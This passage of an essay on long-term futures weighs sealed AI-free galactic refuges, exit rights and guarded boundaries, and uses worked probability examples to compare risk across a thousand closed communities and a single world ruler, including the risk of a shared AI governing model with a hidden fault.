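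A serious argument for sealing the galaxy anyway is that an AI allowed to stop torture would have to watch for it and decide what counted. Human life there would again depend on a machine's judgement, which is what the settlers went there to escape. Another argument is that every society makes choices for its descendants, as emigrants to America did without asking their grandchildren, though those grandchildren could buy a ticket back to Europe. The AI that enforces the ban would also have to stay more capable than the humans there forever, so it would be strong enough to let people out, but it would have orders not to help them.

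Several of kh's own variations would reduce the problem.

| Variation | What it would do for people born in the refuge |
|---|---|
| The ban on AI lasts only 100 or 1,000 years | Later generations could build what they need to leave, if the galaxy is still within reach of others |
| Each person splits into two copies, and one stays behind | Nothing, since the copy outside cannot help the copy inside or its children |
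| AIs revive people elsewhere after they die | Everyone eventually gets out, but a prisoner has to endure a whole life first |
| AIs protect a democratic system | Tyranny is less likely, though a majority could still mistreat a minority |

It would help more if the AI also asked every adult once, in private, whether they wanted to leave, just as kh wants it to ask the first settlers, and took away those who said yes. The people who stayed would not have to receive any news from outside. They would notice that neighbours had disappeared, and some would dislike living with an AI that asked such a question, but this would still intrude on them much less than letting the AI police their government. Letting people leave would rule out hiding the galaxy behind the expansion of the universe, because nobody can travel back across that distance. The refuge would instead need a boundary that the AI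 guards and can open.

One reader of the post feared that humanity would split up across millions or billions of galaxies according to how much contact with AI each person could tolerate. They wanted people to have some shelter from AI without everyone being completely isolated. A guarded boundary would allow that compromise, unlike separation by cosmic distances.

### Many closed communities or one ruler

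A single world government might seem safer than these closed worlds, and it could arise without a treaty. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to develop AGI could become far more powerful than the rest of the world if AI then improves very quickly, for a long time and without outside help. Forethought thinks no one can yet rule this out.

Suppose 10 billion people live in 1,000 closed communities of equal size, and each community independently has a 1 per cent chance of becoming horrific, meaning that its people live in conditions far below any minimum that outsiders would accept. On average, ten communities would become horrific, trapping 100 million people. The chance that none would is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, so at least one almost certainly would.

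Now suppose a single ruler governs all 10 billion people, with the same 1 per cent chance of becoming horrific. The expected number of victims is again 100 million, but the actual number will be either zero or 10 billion.

If nine in ten people in a horrific community can leave for a decent one, the expected number of victims in the divided world falls from 100 million to 10 million. Under the single ruler it stays at 100 million, because people have nowhere else to go.

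| | Expected share of people who are victims | Chance of at least one horrific community | Chance that everyone is a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 closed communities | 1% | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 communities with exit | 0.1% | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| One ruler | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Dividing the world does not by itself reduce the expected number of victims. It spreads the risk, which matters to someone who wants above all to avoid losing everything. The reduction comes from people being able to leave, so a divided world without exit loses its main advantage over a single government.

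The example assumes that a single ruler carries the same 1 per cent risk as the average community, and the ruler's actual risk could be lower or higher. Humanity might choose and constrain one ruler more carefully than it could a thousand. But one ruler has no neighbours to learn from, and nobody is left to correct a mistake. If exit works as in the example, a single ruler would need a risk of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the average community's, to do as well as the thousand communities.

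It matters even more that communities' risks are independent. If every community used the same AI model to govern, a hidden fault could ruin all of them together, and people fleeing one would find the same fault in the next. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of such a shared disaster, and otherwise each community has its own 0.5 per cent chance of disaster. Without exit, the expected share of victims is still about 1 per cent, but exit now lowers it only to about 0.55 per cent because it is useless in the shared disaster. Distance should make shared disasters less likely, though it also makes leaving harder. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, which is mostly about threats to a whole galaxy, argues that settling other stars will almost certainly separate the long-term paths of different civilisations.

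Nine in ten is also a generous estimate of how many would get out. A ruler who runs a horrific community has more to hide than most, and so more reason to stop people leaving. Those who suffer worst, such as prisoners and small children, are usually the least able to leave. Exit may not reduce the number of victims at all if the ruler can replace them. Someone who created digital minds to torment them could make a new one for each that escaped.

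Horrific communities might also outgrow the others. Forethought warns that a free-for-all in space could favour "locust" values, which lead people to seize and consume as much as they can. If each of the ten horrific communities grew to ten times the size of an ordinary one, they would contain about 9 per cent of all people instead of 1 per cent.

The example also assumes that communities face the 1 per cent risk only once. If they faced it every century and never recovered, about 63 per cent would be horrific after a hundred centuries. The expected share under a single ruler would be the same. If each horrific community instead had a 9 per cent chance of recovering every century, the share would level off at around 10 per cent. Contact with other societies may help bring about such recoveries. Ramsahoye credits contact with the Islamic and Byzantine worlds with ending Europe's medieval stagnation.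 Sealed communities would have to recover without that help, as would a world under one ruler.

The comparison changes for someone who cares most about avoiding any horrific community, perhaps because they think no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for one. The chance of avoiding one is 99 per cent under a single ruler and almost zero in the divided world. The divided world would match the single ruler only if each of its 1,000 communities had a risk of about 1 in 100,000 of becoming horrific. An exit right that frees nine people in ten hardly helps, because a million people remain in each horrific community. This person has to prefer either one ruler or an enforcer inside every community, such as Forethought's nightwatchman.

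But a single ruler might be impossible across great distances, since it would need a deputy or a copy of itself in every settlement. If the deputies could each go wrong independently, they would bring back the risks of the divided world. Exact copies would all share any fault in the original.
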